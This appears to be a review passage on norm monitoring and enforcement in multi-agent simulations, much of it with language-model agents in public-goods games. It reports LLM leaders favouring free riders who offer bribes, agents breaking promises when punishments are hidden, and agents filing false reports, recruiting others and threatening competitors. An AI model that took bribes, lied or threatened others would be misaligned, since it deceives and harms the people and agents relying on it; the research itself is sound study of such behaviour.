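Doubling the share of violations that others notice halves the punishment points needed to deter them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes how monitors can raise that share without watching more closely, by reconstructing unseen actions from visible ones. Police who can't observe a black-market sale, for example, may still trace the laundered money. In simulations, monitors using this method detected significantly more violations.

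However, more visibility can weaken a norm among agents that react to what they see. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which five language-model agents each received 10 points per round and one of them, the leader, could fine the others. In some versions, members could also offer the leader private payments. In others, one member was a scripted free rider that always offered the leader one point. Everyone's contributions, offers and fines were either made public or kept hidden.

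The table shows average group earnings when the leader's only instruction was to maximise its own payoff. A group that contributes nothing and receives no fines earns 50.

| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna, hidden | GPT-5.6 Luna, published | Claude Haiku 5.5, hidden | Claude Haiku 5.5, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | 92.5 | 98.4 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| Private payments allowed | 84.7 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
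| Payments and a scripted free rider | 72.2 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 58.0 |

In the Luna groups, leaders fined free riders less if they offered a bribe. When records were hidden, the average fine was 7.7 points for those who offered nothing and 1.8 for those who offered something. If each point in the pot returns 0.5 to every player, the middle of the three settings, withholding 10 points gains a player 5, so an average fine of 7.7 deters free riding. But a free rider who pays a bribe of 1 and a fine of 1.8 still comes out 2.2 ahead. Leaders instructed to put the group first fined less overall but still favoured those who paid bribes.

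Publishing the records showed the other members that bribes worked. With the scripted free rider present, Luna members offered 9 to 16 times as much in bribes once they could see the records. Haiku members almost never offered bribes, yet their groups also earned less when the records were public, and Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing a free rider was enough to lower earnings. Publication helped in one case, raising earnings by 9% in Haiku groups that had no scripted free rider and a leader who had to put the group first. Because the records showed both, the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing peers withhold from that of seeing a leader go easy on them.

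Hiding enforcement can also lead agents to break more promises. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let groups of five agents elect a manager who could punish and reward. When everybody saw each punishment and the reason for it, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 never broke a promise about their contribution. When the target saw only an unexplained loss, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises. In both conditions, DeepSeek V3 stayed honest and Qwen Plus broke about 21% of its promises. The changes are small and rest on five runs per set-up.

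### Messages that may be false

Cooperation also depends on who hears a message. In the same study, groups without a manager cooperated in 59% of decisions without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with private messages alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents cooperated less with private messages (32%) than without messages (56%). Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public statements create norms, while private ones invite side deals that nobody can enforce.

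Whether agents lie depends partly on what they can gain by lying, as in the orchard game of Tirapongprasert and colleagues. In Ye and Steinhardt's shared lake simulation, agents trained on harmful material had little to gain from false reports and filed few, while agents prompted to win at any cost filed far more. A few of the agents trained on harmful material also tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened competitors. Mechanisms tested only against agents that lie when they benefit may therefore fail against agents that lie regardless.

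### Networks, numbers and newcomers

Axelrod's metanorm relies on witnesses. When Carla ignores Ben's dirty pan, all the other agents have a chance of noticing. In Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011), *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, only an agent with links to both Carla and Ben can punish her for it. If the witnesses are fully vengeful, she loses more by ignoring the pan than the 2 points she saves when:

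9 × number of shared contacts × probability of being seen > 2

A probability of 1.2% is enough with 18 shared contacts, but it has to be 7.4% with three and 22% with one. Without shared contacts, nothing forces her to act.

Galán and colleagues simulated 50 agents on 6,000 networks. The norm held for longer where agents had more triangles of mutual contacts. For a given number of triangles, it held less well where agents had more contacts, probably because each extra contact brings more defections to punish, at 2 points each, without adding witnesses. In three networks they analysed closely, all with the same payoffs and mutation rates, the norm was collapsed 95%, 50% and 5% of the time.

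The number of agents may matter less than how they are connected. Lee and colleagues' ranking was the same on grids of 360,000 and 1.44 million players, where each player dealt only with neighbours. In a group where everyone meets, more members can share the punishing. Four points of punishment, split equally, take about 1.3 points from each of three punishers but 0.4 from each of nine. But each of the nine also has more reason to leave the punishing to the others.

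A newcomer that never cooperates lowers earnings both by contributing nothing and by changing how the others behave. Baltaji and Varshney measured the two effects separately. When the scripted free rider joined Luna groups whose leaders cared only about their own payoff, earnings fell by 14.8% with hidden records and by 22.0% with public records. The others' reactions accounted for 2.3 points of the first drop and 12.1 points of the second.

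Seyedin and colleagues concluded that peers without a manager can contain one defector in five but not two. The kind of agents in the majority may matter as much as the number of defectors. Four Claude agents kept a group with one Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation, although Qwen contributed nothing in groups of its own kind. But every mixed group that included Qwen cooperated 9 to 19.5 points less without a manager, including the one in which Qwen was the only habitual defector. A single agent that never contributes lowers the rate in a group of five by 20 points, so these drops do not show that the other agents stopped cooperating.

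### Four yardsticks, different winners

The ranking of methods can change over time even when the design stays the same. In Valencia, groups with messages but no fines earned about as much as groups with both tools in the first five rounds of enforcement. In the next five, the groups with both tools earned 16% more. If the study had ended after the first five rounds, its results would have supported using messages alone.

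Ranking by contributions can also give a different result from ranking by net payoff. In Madmoun and Lahlou's simulations, one-word messages raised agents' contributions but lowered their reported earnings. After enforcement ended, cooperation lasted better with sanctions and communication combined in the Valencia experiment, but with communication alone in the experiment by Janssen et al.

The measured level of cooperation depends on how researchers define it. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so silent groups of Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time while giving only 10 of their 20 tokens. Public messages doubled these contributions, but the cooperation rate could not rise any further.
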